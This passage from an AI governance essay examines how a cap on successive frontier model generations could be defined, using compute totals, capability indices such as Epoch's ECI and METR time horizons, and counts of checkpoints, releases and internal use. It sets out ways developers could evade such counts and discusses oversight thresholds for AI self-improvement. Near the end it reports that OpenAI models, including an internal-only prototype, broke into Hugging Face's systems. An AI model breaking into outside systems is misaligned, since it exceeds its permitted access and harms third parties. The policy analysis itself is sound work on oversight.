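| 15% of the original, adapted from Pistillo and Villalobos | 0.45 × 10²⁶ | All four |
| SB 1047's fixed line for fine-tuning | 0.3 × 10²⁶ | All four |
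| SB 53's frontier-model threshold | Passed during pretraining | None |

### How much compute goes into post-training

The right share depends partly on how large updates are in practice, which few developers publish. Erben and colleagues estimated that fine-tuning Meta's Llama 3 405B, a 2024 model, took about 3.5 × 10²³ operations, roughly 1% of the 3.8 × 10²⁵ used in pretraining. For DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model from January 2025, they put post-training at about 20% of total compute. If the other 80% was pretraining, post-training used a quarter as much compute as pretraining, which is above the 15% line but below the EU's line.

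Two models can't establish a trend, and the Llama figure relies on a guess about how much data each training step used. Still, Erben and colleagues said that a year earlier they probably would not have expected such a large share. DeepSeek was then the only developer of reasoning models to have shared detailed information about its training methods or compute. These figures are old as of late 2026, so a regulator should collect current ones from developers before setting the share.

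There are reasons to expect the share to rise. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, cites an estimate that the world holds about 300 trillion tokens of text, of which leading models were using around 15 trillion. He describes reports that bigger pretraining runs had begun to disappoint developers, although he notes that experts disagreed. Companies were turning to reasoning methods instead. If progress comes more from those methods, laws that use pretraining scale to decide which models matter will become less effective.

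A running total of post-training compute addresses part of this problem, but it leaves out the extra compute that some reasoning methods use to improve results when the model answers. Caputo recommends that regulators also monitor data, the compute used to run models, and advances in algorithms, and that they demand more transparency and strengthen their own capacity.

### Splitting work between copies

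A running total handles updates that a developer makes one after another, but the developer could also train copies of the base model in parallel. It could spend 0.8 × 10²⁶ operations on each of four copies, training one to write code, another to do mathematics and so on, and every copy would stay below the one-third line.

If the developer then merged the four copies, the EU's accounting would add up their separate training and put the merged model 3.2 × 10²⁶ above the original. Erben and colleagues would do the same for an ordinary merger, counting the shared base once. But when a developer builds a mixture-of-experts model (a network that uses different parts for different inputs) from existing models, they suggest counting only the component with the most training by default, so the same four copies would add 0.8 × 10²⁶. They concede that this could allow developers to hide compute, and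 say regulators may have to add up all the components if that happens. Developers would be tempted to do so as soon as a succession cap took effect, so it would be safer to add up all the components from the start.

The developer could also keep the copies separate and use software to send each question to the right specialist. Erben and colleagues would not add up the copies' compute, because such a combination typically has no abilities that its members lack. That is reasonable for a law about the power of individual models, but under a cap, reviewers would have four retrained models to examine and no counted event to trigger a review.

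A single running total of the compute used to train all descendants of the last reviewed model would close this gap. But it would also count abandoned experiments, so the rule might exempt copies that the developer deletes under supervision without using them or their outputs.

### Moving work out of the count

The largest gap in the EU's accounting is that a model's total excludes the compute used to train the model it was distilled from. Suppose a developer makes a private copy of its model and uses 2 × 10²⁶ operations to improve the copy through reinforcement learning. The developer then uses 0.3 × 10²⁶ operations to generate answers from the copy and train the official model on them. Only the 0.3 × 10²⁶ counts toward the official model's total, although that model may have gained much of the copy's improvement.

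Pistillo and Villalobos warn about a similar scheme in which the developer never releases the teacher. They estimate from earlier experiments that distillation and related techniques can cut the compute needed for a given performance by up to a factor of ten. They propose either applying the rules to a student whenever its teacher exceeds the compute threshold, or lowering the threshold tenfold for students.

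The first repair suits a succession cap better. The developer would add the compute used to train the teacher since the last review to the student's total. Dividing the one-third threshold by ten instead would lower it to about 3% of the original model's compute, and many students that had learned little would then count as new models.

Developers could also use synthetic data to get around a cap. The Commission does not count the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, because such data may be impossible to tell from other public text. A developer could therefore publish its own synthetic data shortly before training on it. Rivals could then use the data too, but the developer might accept that in exchange for an extra model generation. A cap could instead require developers to count the compute used to generate all their own synthetic data, published or not, since they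 could hardly claim not to recognise it.

The exclusion for experiments covers compute that improves a model only through "lessons learnt by humans". This wording may become harder to interpret as AI takes over more of the research. If an AI system designs an experiment, reads the results and changes the training method, no human has to learn anything, so on a literal reading the compute counts. A developer would surely argue that the exclusion still applies. Counting all such experiments could add much of a lab's research compute to one model's total, so drafters should settle the question before a dispute arises.

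Erben and colleagues also suggest letting developers skip tracking activities that together use less than 20% of total training compute. After one update in the worked example, the total is 3.8 × 10²⁶ operations, and 20% of that is 0.76 × 10²⁶, so the developer could leave almost the entire update untracked. The proposal would reduce paperwork under a threshold set in factors of ten, but it would make a one-third threshold nearly useless.

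A developer can also get better results without training, by letting the model use more compute on each answer. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual amount can replace about a hundredfold increase in training compute. They would convert the extra compute into its training equivalent and count it. They doubt that many developers would use this method to escape regulation, because it makes every answer more expensive, but a developer that uses the model in its own research may find a few excellent answers worth the cost. Since the weights stay the same, it seems simpler for reviewers to test the model with as much compute per answer as the developer intends to use.

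Inspectors would struggle to detect many of these schemes from outside. Hardware records show how much computing took place but, as Erben and colleagues note, not which activity used it. Reinforcement learning is especially easy to disguise because much of it consists of generating answers, which a model also does for customers.

### Larger base models and better methods

If the threshold is a share of the original model's training compute, it rises with that compute. If the original took 3 × 10²⁷ operations, an update could take almost 10²⁷ without counting against the developer's allowance. That is more than three times the pretraining compute of the model in the worked example. The developer would also have a reason to overstate the original's compute within the error margin, because doing so would raise the threshold.

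A fixed maximum, like the 3 × 10²⁵ operations in SB 1047, would prevent this. But that amount is 10% of the base model's training compute in the worked example, and only 1% for a model trained with ten times as much. As models grew, ordinary updates would start to count as new models, so a regulator would have to raise the maximum regularly.

Better training methods are a harder problem because they let developers get more from the same compute. Suppose a developer's methods have become twice as efficient since it pretrained the base model. An update of 0.8 × 10²⁶ operations then does as much as 1.6 × 10²⁶ would have with the old methods. In effective compute, which adjusts for such improvements, the update is more than half the size of the original and should count as a new model immediately.

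Pistillo and Villalobos propose a partial correction for one technique, enlarging a trained network instead of training a large one from scratch. They report that this saves 20% to 76% of the compute, and they would lower thresholds to match. With the largest saving, the threshold in the worked example would fall from 1.0 × 10²⁶ to 0.24 × 10²⁶ operations.

A general correction would require measuring how much more efficient training has become. Erben and colleagues say the necessary experiments are prohibitively expensive, and ask whether regulators could fund some of them. The efficiency gain also depends on the task. In a 2023 experiment they cite, extra training that used only about 2% of the original compute raised a small model's score on a standard mathematics test from 45% to 68%. A large gain on one test doesn't imply a similar gain elsewhere, but a threshold of 15% or one third of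 the original compute would not have counted this update.

A compute limit also encourages developers to look for such savings. Erben and colleagues expect regulatory thresholds to steer research towards methods that use less compute, and a succession cap would strengthen that incentive. A developer that halved the compute needed for a given improvement could fit twice as much improvement into its uncounted updates. To correct for this, a regulator would have to measure how much each update improved the model's capabilities, and it could then count that gain directly instead of compute.

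## Counting jumps in measured capability

A succession cap could define a new generation by what a model can do, regardless of how the developer made it. A generation would begin when a model beats the last reviewed model by a set amount on an agreed test. Measured capability is closer than compute to what reviewers want to know, but someone has to choose the test and decide how large a gain counts.

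### OpenAI's "generational model improvement"

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) already refers to a jump of this kind. The company tests its models for dangerous abilities in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. If a model reaches the higher of two danger levels, "Critical", in any of these areas, OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

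A model reaches the Critical level for self-improvement if it is a "superhuman research-scientist agent", or if it causes a "generational model improvement" in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024 and keeps up that pace for several months. OpenAI's example is going from o1 to o3, two of its early reasoning models, in four weeks.

OpenAI apparently thinks a generation took about 20 weeks in 2024 (five times four weeks). It previewed o1 in September 2024, announced o3 that December and released it in April 2025, so the step from o1 to o3 took 14 or 31 weeks, depending on which o3 date one uses, and neither interval confirms the 20-week figure. Neither interval measures how much better o3 was, which a regulator would have to know to recognise another step of the same size.

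*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a LessWrong post from May 2026, makes this criticism in more detail. OpenAI gives no operational definition of a generational improvement, no way to tell whether two improvements are equivalent, and no number for "several months". The post also argues that the threshold comes too late. If "several" means six, a model would have to produce as much progress as 30 months at the 2024 rate before the rule applied (the post rounds this up to three years). OpenAI also judges the matter alone, and in its safety report on GPT-5.5, self-improvement was the only one of the three areas with no outside evaluator.

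The post would replace the clause with a numerical threshold, halting development when models could do tasks that take a skilled person two months, as measured by METR. That threshold is testable, but a developer would cross it only once, and a succession cap needs a step that can repeat.

OpenAI's later statements move somewhat towards measurement but give no new definition. In August the company promised in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) to revise the framework, but did not say what a generation is. In September *Research acceleration* (2026) described OpenAI's measurements of AI-assisted research as preliminary and called for shared standards. A November follow-up with the same main title includes a measure called "OpenAI ECI", apparently named after the public index described below.

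OpenAI has used its Critical level once, for cybersecurity rather than self-improvement, so the clause about generational improvement played no part. Mowshowitz wrote in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that the company had "invoked the critical threshold" for Astra, then an unreleased model, without giving the category. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical abilities in cybersecurity. It confirmed the finding on September 1 in *Path to Astra* (2026) and released the model two days later as GPT-6 Astra.

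### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, publishes an index that could supply the missing number. It combines 41 benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. A single benchmark can't compare models over many years, because early models fail nearly all of it and later ones pass nearly all of it. Epoch therefore uses the scores of models tested on several benchmarks to work out how hard each benchmark is relative to the others.

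The index assumes that a model's expected score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve,

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(c − d))),

where c is the model's capability, d is the benchmark's difficulty and a is the steepness of the curve. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch estimates all these values together and then stretches the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150. A score means nothing by itself, but Epoch intends a ten-point gain to be equally impressive anywhere on the scale.

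Epoch estimates that the best score has risen about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a threshold of seven points would equal about six months of progress. In November 2026, Epoch reported a record score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, compared with 169 for GPT-6 Astra.

Scores can change after publication because Epoch re-estimates the whole index as new results come in. Lee's earlier comparison, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gave Astra 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 164. Astra's score has since risen by three points, almost half of a seven-point threshold. Uncertainty about Fable 5.1's current score makes Fable 5.2 hard to classify. If Fable 5.1 is still at 164, Fable 5.2's gain is ten points. If Fable 5.1 has also risen by three, the gain is exactly seven, and a slight further revision could decide whether Fable 5.2 counts.

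A single number also doesn't show when a model improves more in some abilities than in others. Lee reports that Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics version of the index but scored 164 on the software version, behind Fable 5.1 at 167. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) splits the same kind of data into four abilities and finds that models are ahead of every human group on scientific knowledge and reasoning, while human experts still lead on what it calls fluid intelligence.

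Lewis (2026) raises a more basic objection in *General capability*, arguing that no one has a scale on which each extra unit means the same amount of improvement, as each extra degree Celsius means the same amount of heating. Lewis compares Epoch's index to IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 is not really the same increase in intelligence as the step from 85 to 100, because statistical assumptions set the spacing. This seems right, but it matters less for a threshold than for some other uses of the index. Seven points can work as a convention for deciding when to call in reviewers, even if nobody can say how much improvement seven points represent.

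### METR's time horizon

METR measures a model's capability by how long its tasks take people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's time horizon as how long skilled people take to do the tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. METR has people and models attempt the same tasks, most of them in software. It then fits a curve in which the model's chance of success falls with the logarithm of the human time. The time horizon is the human time at which that chance is 50%.

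The natural step on this measure is a doubling. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) give the latest figures in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They found that horizons double about every 3.6 months and that public models have horizons of up to 27 hours. A developer keeping pace with that trend would produce 3.3 new generations a year if every doubling counted as one, or 1.7 if only a fourfold rise did.

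Estimates for single models are much less certain than the trend. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, a range of more than three doublings. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR later put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, which lies entirely within the one for Opus 4.6. Because both models faced the same kind of tasks, the comparison between them may be more certain than the separate estimates, but I would not want to fine a company based on it.

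The intervals were so wide because METR was running out of hard tasks. Only 5 of its 228 tasks took people at least 16 hours. The human times were also uncertain, since METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) used measured times for only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and estimates for the rest.

METR's November update added longer tasks and some that call for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports much weaker results on the judgment tasks. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Judgment tasks matter most for deciding whether a model can run research by itself, but they are also the hardest to score.

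In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) doubts that such measures describe real work at all. He compared horizons estimated from benchmarks with those OpenAI and Google reported from internal use. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's and 41 times longer than Google's. Naam also thinks the gap is growing. If so, a cap based on METR's measure would count some generations too early, which would hurt developers but not safety.

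Some measurement errors affect comparisons between models less than they affect absolute levels. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that a systematic error in the human times could shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that doubles every horizon doesn't change the ratio between two models' horizons. A rule based on jumps can therefore tolerate some errors that would make a fixed threshold unreliable.

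Equal ratios between time horizons are not always equal steps in capability, though. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 26 AI models and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Outside that range, the relationship between task length and difficulty was close to regular, so the problem is probably smaller for current models, whose horizons are many hours long.

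### Choosing the model to compare with

A rule about jumps needs a baseline. Suppose the threshold is seven points on Epoch's index and a developer's last reviewed model scores 160. The developer then makes three more, which score 164, 168 and 172.

| Score | Gain over the preceding model | Gain over the last counted model |
|---|---|---|
| 164 | 4 | 4 |
| 168 | 4 | 8 (counts) |
| 172 | 4 | 4 |

If the rule compares each model with the one just before it, a developer can keep adding four points at a time forever without any model counting as new. Under a rule that compares each model with the last one that counted, the model scoring 168 counts. Once reviewers examine it, it becomes the new baseline, so a model scoring 172 is only four points above the baseline. As with the running total of compute, the baseline should stay at the last reviewed model if reviewers fall behind.

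The baseline should also be the developer's own model rather than the industry's best. Otherwise a company ten points behind its rivals could replace its model twice, gaining four points each time, without using any of its allowance or having its reviewers examine either replacement.

Comparing a new model with an old one takes more than looking up the old one's score. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, warns that results in earlier reports are generally not comparable with the new ones, because the company keeps changing its tests and the software that grades them. OpenAI also dropped two security tests that recent models had nearly mastered, and some of its figures for older models come from later versions of those models. Under a cap, the developer would therefore have to keep the exact weights of the last reviewed model so that the examiner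 could run the same tests on both models.

Even then, chance affects the result. If each score could be off by two points, and the errors are independent, the difference between two scores could be off by about √(2² + 2²) ≈ 2.8 points. A measured gain of eight could then mean a true gain anywhere from about 5.2 to 10.8. If a regulator treated uncertain scores like uncertain compute figures and counted every model whose highest plausible gain reached seven, any measured gain above about 4.2 would count. Developers would also have to hand over every test result. Otherwise, they could repeat a test until the new model scored low enough not to count.

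### Charging for the size of a jump

A limit on the number of jumps doesn't limit progress. Under a cap of two counted events a year, a developer at 160 could jump to 180 and then to 200 in the same year. The cap would even give it a reason to make larger jumps, because a 20-point jump and a 7-point jump would each count as one event.

The remedy is to charge for size. Let θ be the number of points in one unit and N the number of units a year. A jump of g points then costs g/θ units, and the year's gains must satisfy

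g₁ + g₂ + … + gₖ ≤ Nθ.

With two units of seven points each, the developer can gain at most 14 points in the year and finish no higher than 174. The jump from 160 to 168 uses 8/7, or about 1.14 units. That leaves about 0.86 of a unit, or six points.

The limit holds only if the remaining balance restricts small steps too. If steps below seven points were exempt, the developer could use up its 14 points and then add almost seven more. In the example, the developer may use the model that scores 172, because four points is within its balance of six, but it may not use one that scores 175.

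This cap of fourteen points a year matches the recent trend, so it would slow progress only if progress sped up. Many supporters of pacing want roughly this kind of limit. The policy writer Dean Ball, who signed the July statement, says in Mowshowitz's post that the slowdown he has in mind would still leave progress "much faster than even today's rate".

Counting larger jumps as more of the yearly allowance has two drawbacks. First, it makes the succession cap closer to a limit on the rate of progress. A developer may still use the whole allowance in one jump, leaving reviewers to examine a year of progress at once, so drafters who want manageable reviews would also need to limit the size of single jumps. Second, it depends on adding points together, which makes Lewis's objection a serious one. If seven points near the top of the scale represent a bigger advance than seven points lower down,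 the same allowance permits more progress every year as scores rise.

### Gains that the index misses

A seven-point rule can miss a large change in one dangerous ability. In Lee's comparison, GPT-6 Astra scored 166 and OpenAI's previous leading model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 162. If people had last reviewed Sol, the rule would have treated Astra as the same generation. Yet OpenAI had rated Sol below Critical in cybersecurity and found that Astra needed much stricter safeguards, even for use inside the company.

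Epoch acknowledges that highly specialised models may get low scores despite being very capable in their own field. A developer could build such a model deliberately. A model trained to do AI research and little else might show little gain on the general index, although it is the kind of model that people should examine before it helps build the next one.

Separate thresholds for separate abilities would help. Epoch already publishes versions of its index for mathematics, software and cybersecurity, and the AI Futures Project suggests an index focused on risky abilities such as automating AI research. But more thresholds bring more false alarms. If five tests each have a 5% chance of falsely indicating a jump, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%.

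Under a succession cap, a developer wants the gain between two models to look small, so it has a reason to make the old model, rather than the new one, look more capable than it is. It could train the old model hard on the benchmarks just before a review to set a high baseline. A much better successor built without that training might then score only a few points higher.

Private benchmarks, which the AI Futures Project recommends for an official index, would make this harder, because a developer can't easily prepare a model for questions the developer hasn't seen. Examiners could also replace some of the questions after each review and test both models on the new ones. Even with both steps, a model may score below its real ability, so a low score alone can't prove that a gain was small.

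Saturated benchmarks understate gains even when no one intends them to. *A benchmark is a sensor* compares a benchmark to an instrument that responds only within a certain range. In Epoch's formula, with a steepness of 0.1, a seven-point gain in capability raises a score of 50% to about 67%, but a score of 97% only to 98.5%. A few badly worded questions could hide the second improvement entirely. A regulator that relied on last year's tests would therefore see measured progress slow as models mastered them. It would need harder tests ready before the old ones became saturated, and METR's experience suggests that this is expensive, since skilled people must spend days on each long task to establish how hard it is.

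### Better results from the same weights

Better software tools and longer reasoning can both improve a model after training ends. A capability test can detect these gains if examiners use the same tools and settings as the developer.

Under its framework, OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower limit on what a model can do, because people keep finding better ways to use models. It also requires a new assessment if it significantly changes how it deploys an existing model and the old assessment no longer reasonably applies.

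Suppose the last reviewed model scored 160 with the tools of the time. Better tools raise the same model to 165, and a successor with those tools scores 169. If examiners give both models the new tools, the successor's gain is four points, which is too small to count. But reviewers studied the old model only with its original tools, and the successor scores nine points higher than that. A rule meant to show when the last review is out of date should use the nine-point gain, which means testing the old model on current questions but with its original tools.

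Improvements are hard to count when outside programmers find ways to make a model far more capable after its release. A new review would then make sense, but it would be unfair to count other people's work against the developer's allowance. The limit could apply only to gains from tools and settings that the developer uses or supplies.

### Testing models that outsiders can't use

Epoch and METR test mainly public models. A cap would also have to cover models that a company never releases, so examiners would need access to them, and the company couldn't be allowed to choose the scale alone. Anthropic, for instance, runs its own version of Epoch's index with hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones, according to a reference page titled *Epoch AI*.

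A law that set a threshold of seven points would have to specify whose scale to use, because the choice makes a large difference. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) discusses a chart of Anthropic's internal scores that METR published in November, and uses a trend of 29 points a year. At that rate, a seven-point gain takes about three months, compared with six months on the public index. Faster progress at Anthropic may explain part of the difference, but nobody can tell how much from these two numbers alone.

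The same chart shows roughly how much a model varies within a generation. Two of the unreleased models share dates with public ones, and dprkay guesses that each pair is two checkpoints of a single pretrained model. The scores within the pairs differ by 1.6 to 1.7 points. If the guess is right, ordinary differences between checkpoints would stay well below a seven-point threshold. Routine repairs should also stay below it, since fixing a security hole rarely makes a model much better at mathematics or programming.

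### Learning the result too late

A developer can't be sure how capable a model is until the model exists. The developer can declare a pretraining run or a compute budget in advance, but it can only forecast a capability score, and forecasts are sometimes wrong. OpenAI's August 7 announcement about Astra was based on evaluations from the previous few days, and the company had reached its conclusion the night before. By then, OpenAI had done much of the work on the model.

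Early tests would reduce the surprise. OpenAI's framework provides for testing a checkpoint during development when the company's forecasts point to a severe risk, and a cap could require such tests at regular intervals. Where company rules pair effective compute with elapsed time, staff at least know in advance when the next test is due. But a model's capability can rise a lot in the last stage of training, so an early score might understate what the finished model can do.

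Suppose a developer with an allowance of 14 points a year finishes training and finds that its new model has gained 20. The regulator could make the developer keep the model out of use until enough allowance has built up. Ordering the developer to delete the model would be harsh and might encourage it to hide the next one. If the allowance builds up steadily, a jump of g points requires a wait of g/14 years from the previous counted event, which is about 17 months for 20 points and about seven months for 8 points.

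During the wait, a valuable model would sit on the company's servers while its staff worked on the next one. Experience with Astra suggests they would have enough computing power. After OpenAI restricted work on the model in August, the computing power that its reinforcement learning teams gave to Astra-class models fell by 59% in a week, but their increased use of other models offset about 85% of the decline, according to OpenAI's September figures. A developer that had to shelve one model could therefore move its chips to a successor almost at once, and would be tempted to let the shelved model help build it.

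## Counting checkpoints, releases and first internal use

A developer chooses when to save a copy of a model, when to release it and when to start using it for work, though it can't choose how capable the model will turn out to be. A cap could count any of these three events, which usually happen in that order.

### Checkpoints

Developers save checkpoints far too often for each one to count as a new model under a cap. In 2023, Biderman and colleagues published Pythia, a family of small language models, so that others could study training. For each model they released 154 checkpoints from a single pretraining run of 143,000 steps. These include the untrained network and ten checkpoints from the first 512 steps, and the run would have reached a cap of four checkpoints a year by its fourth step. The rest were saved every thousand steps.

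Developers cannot realistically solve this by saving checkpoints less often. Meta's 2024 report on training Llama 3 405B records 466 interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. An interrupted run has to go back to its last checkpoint, so if Meta had saved only once a week, the run would hardly ever have reached the next save.

Nearly all checkpoints go unused, so reviewers can ignore them until someone picks one for a job. Checkpoints are still useful for identifying which model was reviewed. An examiner can compute a hash of the reviewed checkpoint, a short code that changes if even one weight changes, and later compare it with the hash of the model in use. Developers already tie some documents to a particular checkpoint. In its report on Grok 4.6, xAI states that its test results come from "the final deployed checkpoint" unless it notes otherwise.

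### What California counts as a release

Anyone can observe a public release, and California's SB 53 already requires a developer to publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a "new frontier model" or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. In the text archived by AGORA, deploying means letting an outside party use, change or copy the model, or build it into other software. It doesn't include use inside the company or giving outsiders access mainly so that they can help develop or evaluate the model.

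SB 53 does not define "substantially modified". Large developers set their own test for it in the safety frameworks they must publish. Frontier developers with revenues of $500 million or less must produce a shorter report when they deploy a substantially modified model. They don't have to publish a framework, so they don't have to disclose what they count as a substantial modification.

The larger companies have not drawn this line clearly either. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with SB 53 and EU rules, provides for published assessments "when a model launches" but gives no test for a substantial modification. It is more specific about models covered by the EU's AI Act. OpenAI will update its report on such a model if, for example, further post-training materially changes what it can do. Every six months OpenAI also decides whether to update the reports on its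 most capable models, and it considers this unnecessary if it plans to release a more capable model within a month. A company that replaced its models with more capable ones every three weeks would always qualify for that exception.

xAI (2026) commits itself to a full risk assessment at least once a year. The release of an updated model is among the events that "may" lead to a smaller evaluation in between, but xAI's framework has no test for a substantial modification either. Anthropic uses the same phrase as the law when it recommends that developers update their safety reports. A compliance guide, JD Supra's *California SB 53*, advises developers to define the term in their own internal policies.

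The state's yearly review of SB 53 is unlikely to settle what the phrase means. The law directs officials to reconsider only the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", and the California Department of Technology's public comment form lists the same three. A court or the Legislature could still define the phrase.

Such vagueness is tolerable in a transparency law, where a developer that reads the law narrowly publishes fewer reports than it should. Under a succession cap, it would let each developer decide how many of its models count toward the limit.

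### Disputes over release documents

Before SB 53, companies had argued about which releases need safety documents. At the White House in 2023, leading developers promised reports on "all new significant model public releases", but they did not settle what made a release significant.

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without its usual safety report (a "system card"). A spokesperson told TechCrunch that none would follow because GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model". When OpenAI added the model to ChatGPT a month later, Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said that GPT-4.1 introduced no new ways of interacting and was no more intelligent than the already released o3. But GPT-4.1 was better at programming than some of OpenAI's earlier models, and programming is the skill most relevant to AI research.

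OpenAI compared GPT-4.1 with the best model it had already released. SB 53 instead defines a frontier model by training compute, so a new model above the threshold needs a report even if it is weaker than its predecessor. A succession cap should probably be closer to OpenAI's approach, since a weaker model doesn't replace the strongest one, but someone other than the developer would have to make the comparison.

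Google gave a different reason for releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without a report. It released the model in March 2025 as "experimental" and published a model card, its version of a system card, about three weeks later. Tulsee Doshi, who led the Gemini product team, told TechCrunch that an experimental release was a limited way to gather feedback before a full launch.

A developer could make the same argument under SB 53, claiming that a preview's primary purpose is to evaluate the model. This would be a weak argument for a model open to the general public, because most people use a chatbot to get something done. It would be stronger for a preview limited to a few hundred companies that send back bug reports, although those companies might use the model for months.

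In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4 without a system card. Nolan (2025) reported that the company claimed to have evaluated the model internally but gave no details. This was a failure to report, and there was no dispute about whether Grok 4 was new.

SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and the first public dispute over it came a month later. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own framework required (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). OpenAI had published a report on the model, so nobody disputed that the release counted. They disagreed about a clause requiring protections against misaligned behaviour in models with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI said the clause applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods, and it believed this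 model could not. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive test for such independence.

OpenAI published its reading of the clause in the safety report released with the model. The Midas Project objected that a company should clarify its rules before a release, not during one. That objection is stronger for a cap, because a developer that has used up its allowance would have a strong incentive to claim that the words "new model" are ambiguous. Someone other than the developer should interpret the definition before the release.

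### Labels and names

If a cap counted only full launches, releasing a model as a preview would postpone the count. Gemini 2.5 Pro left its preview stage on June 17, 2025, twelve weeks after its experimental release. Google replaced the public version more than once in that time, which was long enough for two of the six-week reviews in the earlier example. A release should therefore count once anyone outside the developer gets access for any purpose other than testing on the developer's behalf, whatever the developer calls it.

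Names are no better as a guide. xAI (2025) lists eight Grok models and the approximate month in which each began training. The list has only four starting months, and Grok 3, Grok 4, Grok Code Fast 1 and Grok 4 Fast all share September 2024. A shared month doesn't prove that models share a base, but the list shows how far a count of names can differ from a count of training runs. Under a cap on names, a developer would use fewer of them. xAI could ship every improvement as an update to "Grok 4", much as OpenAI changed GPT-4o in April 2025 without renaming it.

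One name can also cover several models at once. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, the name referred to a system in ChatGPT with a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router that chose between them for each question. Smaller versions took over when a user reached a usage limit. A developer could replace only the reasoning model, or send 1% of questions to a new model and raise the share over several months. Neither change would involve a launch to count. In the Grok 4.6 report, xAI promises never to fall back silently to other models. A cap would still need to treat each set of weights behind a name as a separate model, and to count a new one from the first question it answers for a customer.

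### Detecting changes from outside

Outsiders can often tell when a company has changed a model without renaming it. Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and found that its accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones had fallen from 84% to 51%. Such a comparison reveals a change only if the change affects the task the researchers chose.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin developed a more general method in *Model Equality Testing* (2024). An examiner sends the same prompts to a reference model and to the service under test, then checks whether the two sets of answers could have come from the same source. Their measure of the difference is

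MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)],

where x and x′ are answers from the reference model, y and y′ are answers from the service, k is a score for how similar two texts are, and E denotes an average. If the two models behave identically, answers from different sources resemble each other as much as answers from the same source do, and the terms cancel to zero. With an average of ten answers per prompt, the median detection rate across a range of alterations was 77.4%. In the summer of 2024 the researchers tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models. Eleven gave answers that did not match the weights Meta had published.

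Some services also reveal the probability that the model assigned to each token, which makes detection much cheaper. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that requests one token at a time and checks for shifts in these probabilities. The method could detect a single step of fine-tuning at about a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods. A developer can defeat it by hiding the probabilities, though a regulator could require access to them.

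Such tests would catch a developer that replaced a reviewed model under its old name, if the examiner had kept the reviewed model's answers. They work less well for counting new models. A test sensitive enough to detect one step of fine-tuning will also detect every harmless repair, and it measures whether a model has changed rather than how much it has improved. A detected change should lead an examiner to ask for the training records. None of these methods works on a model that outsiders can't query.

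### Models that never leave the company

A release count doesn't work when a developer keeps its best models private. Suppose a company uses model A to build B, B to build C, and C to build D, but releases only A and D. People outside the company would count one succession when there had been three, and they would have had no chance to examine B or C before each helped build the next model. The LessWrong post's growing gap between releases has the same weakness.

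A cap on releases could make this worse. If each release uses up part of a limited allowance, a developer has a reason to wait until a model is much better than the last one. The public would then see fewer models, and each would be further behind the models the company used in its own research.

In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that one such model existed, after some of its models broke into Hugging Face's systems. On July 21 OpenAI (2026) attributed the break-in to GPT-5.6 Sol, its leading public model, and "an even more capable pre-release model". A week later it corrected this description, saying the second model was an "internal-only research prototype" that it had never intended to release. OpenAI had since deactivated and encrypted the prototype and restricted researchers' access to it.

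OpenAI did not say whether the prototype had helped to build other models. But a count of releases would have missed it, although it was more capable than anything the company offered the public and had already done harm outside the company. As the change in wording shows, a rule that covered "pre-release" models but not research prototypes would have depended on a distinction that OpenAI itself got wrong at first.

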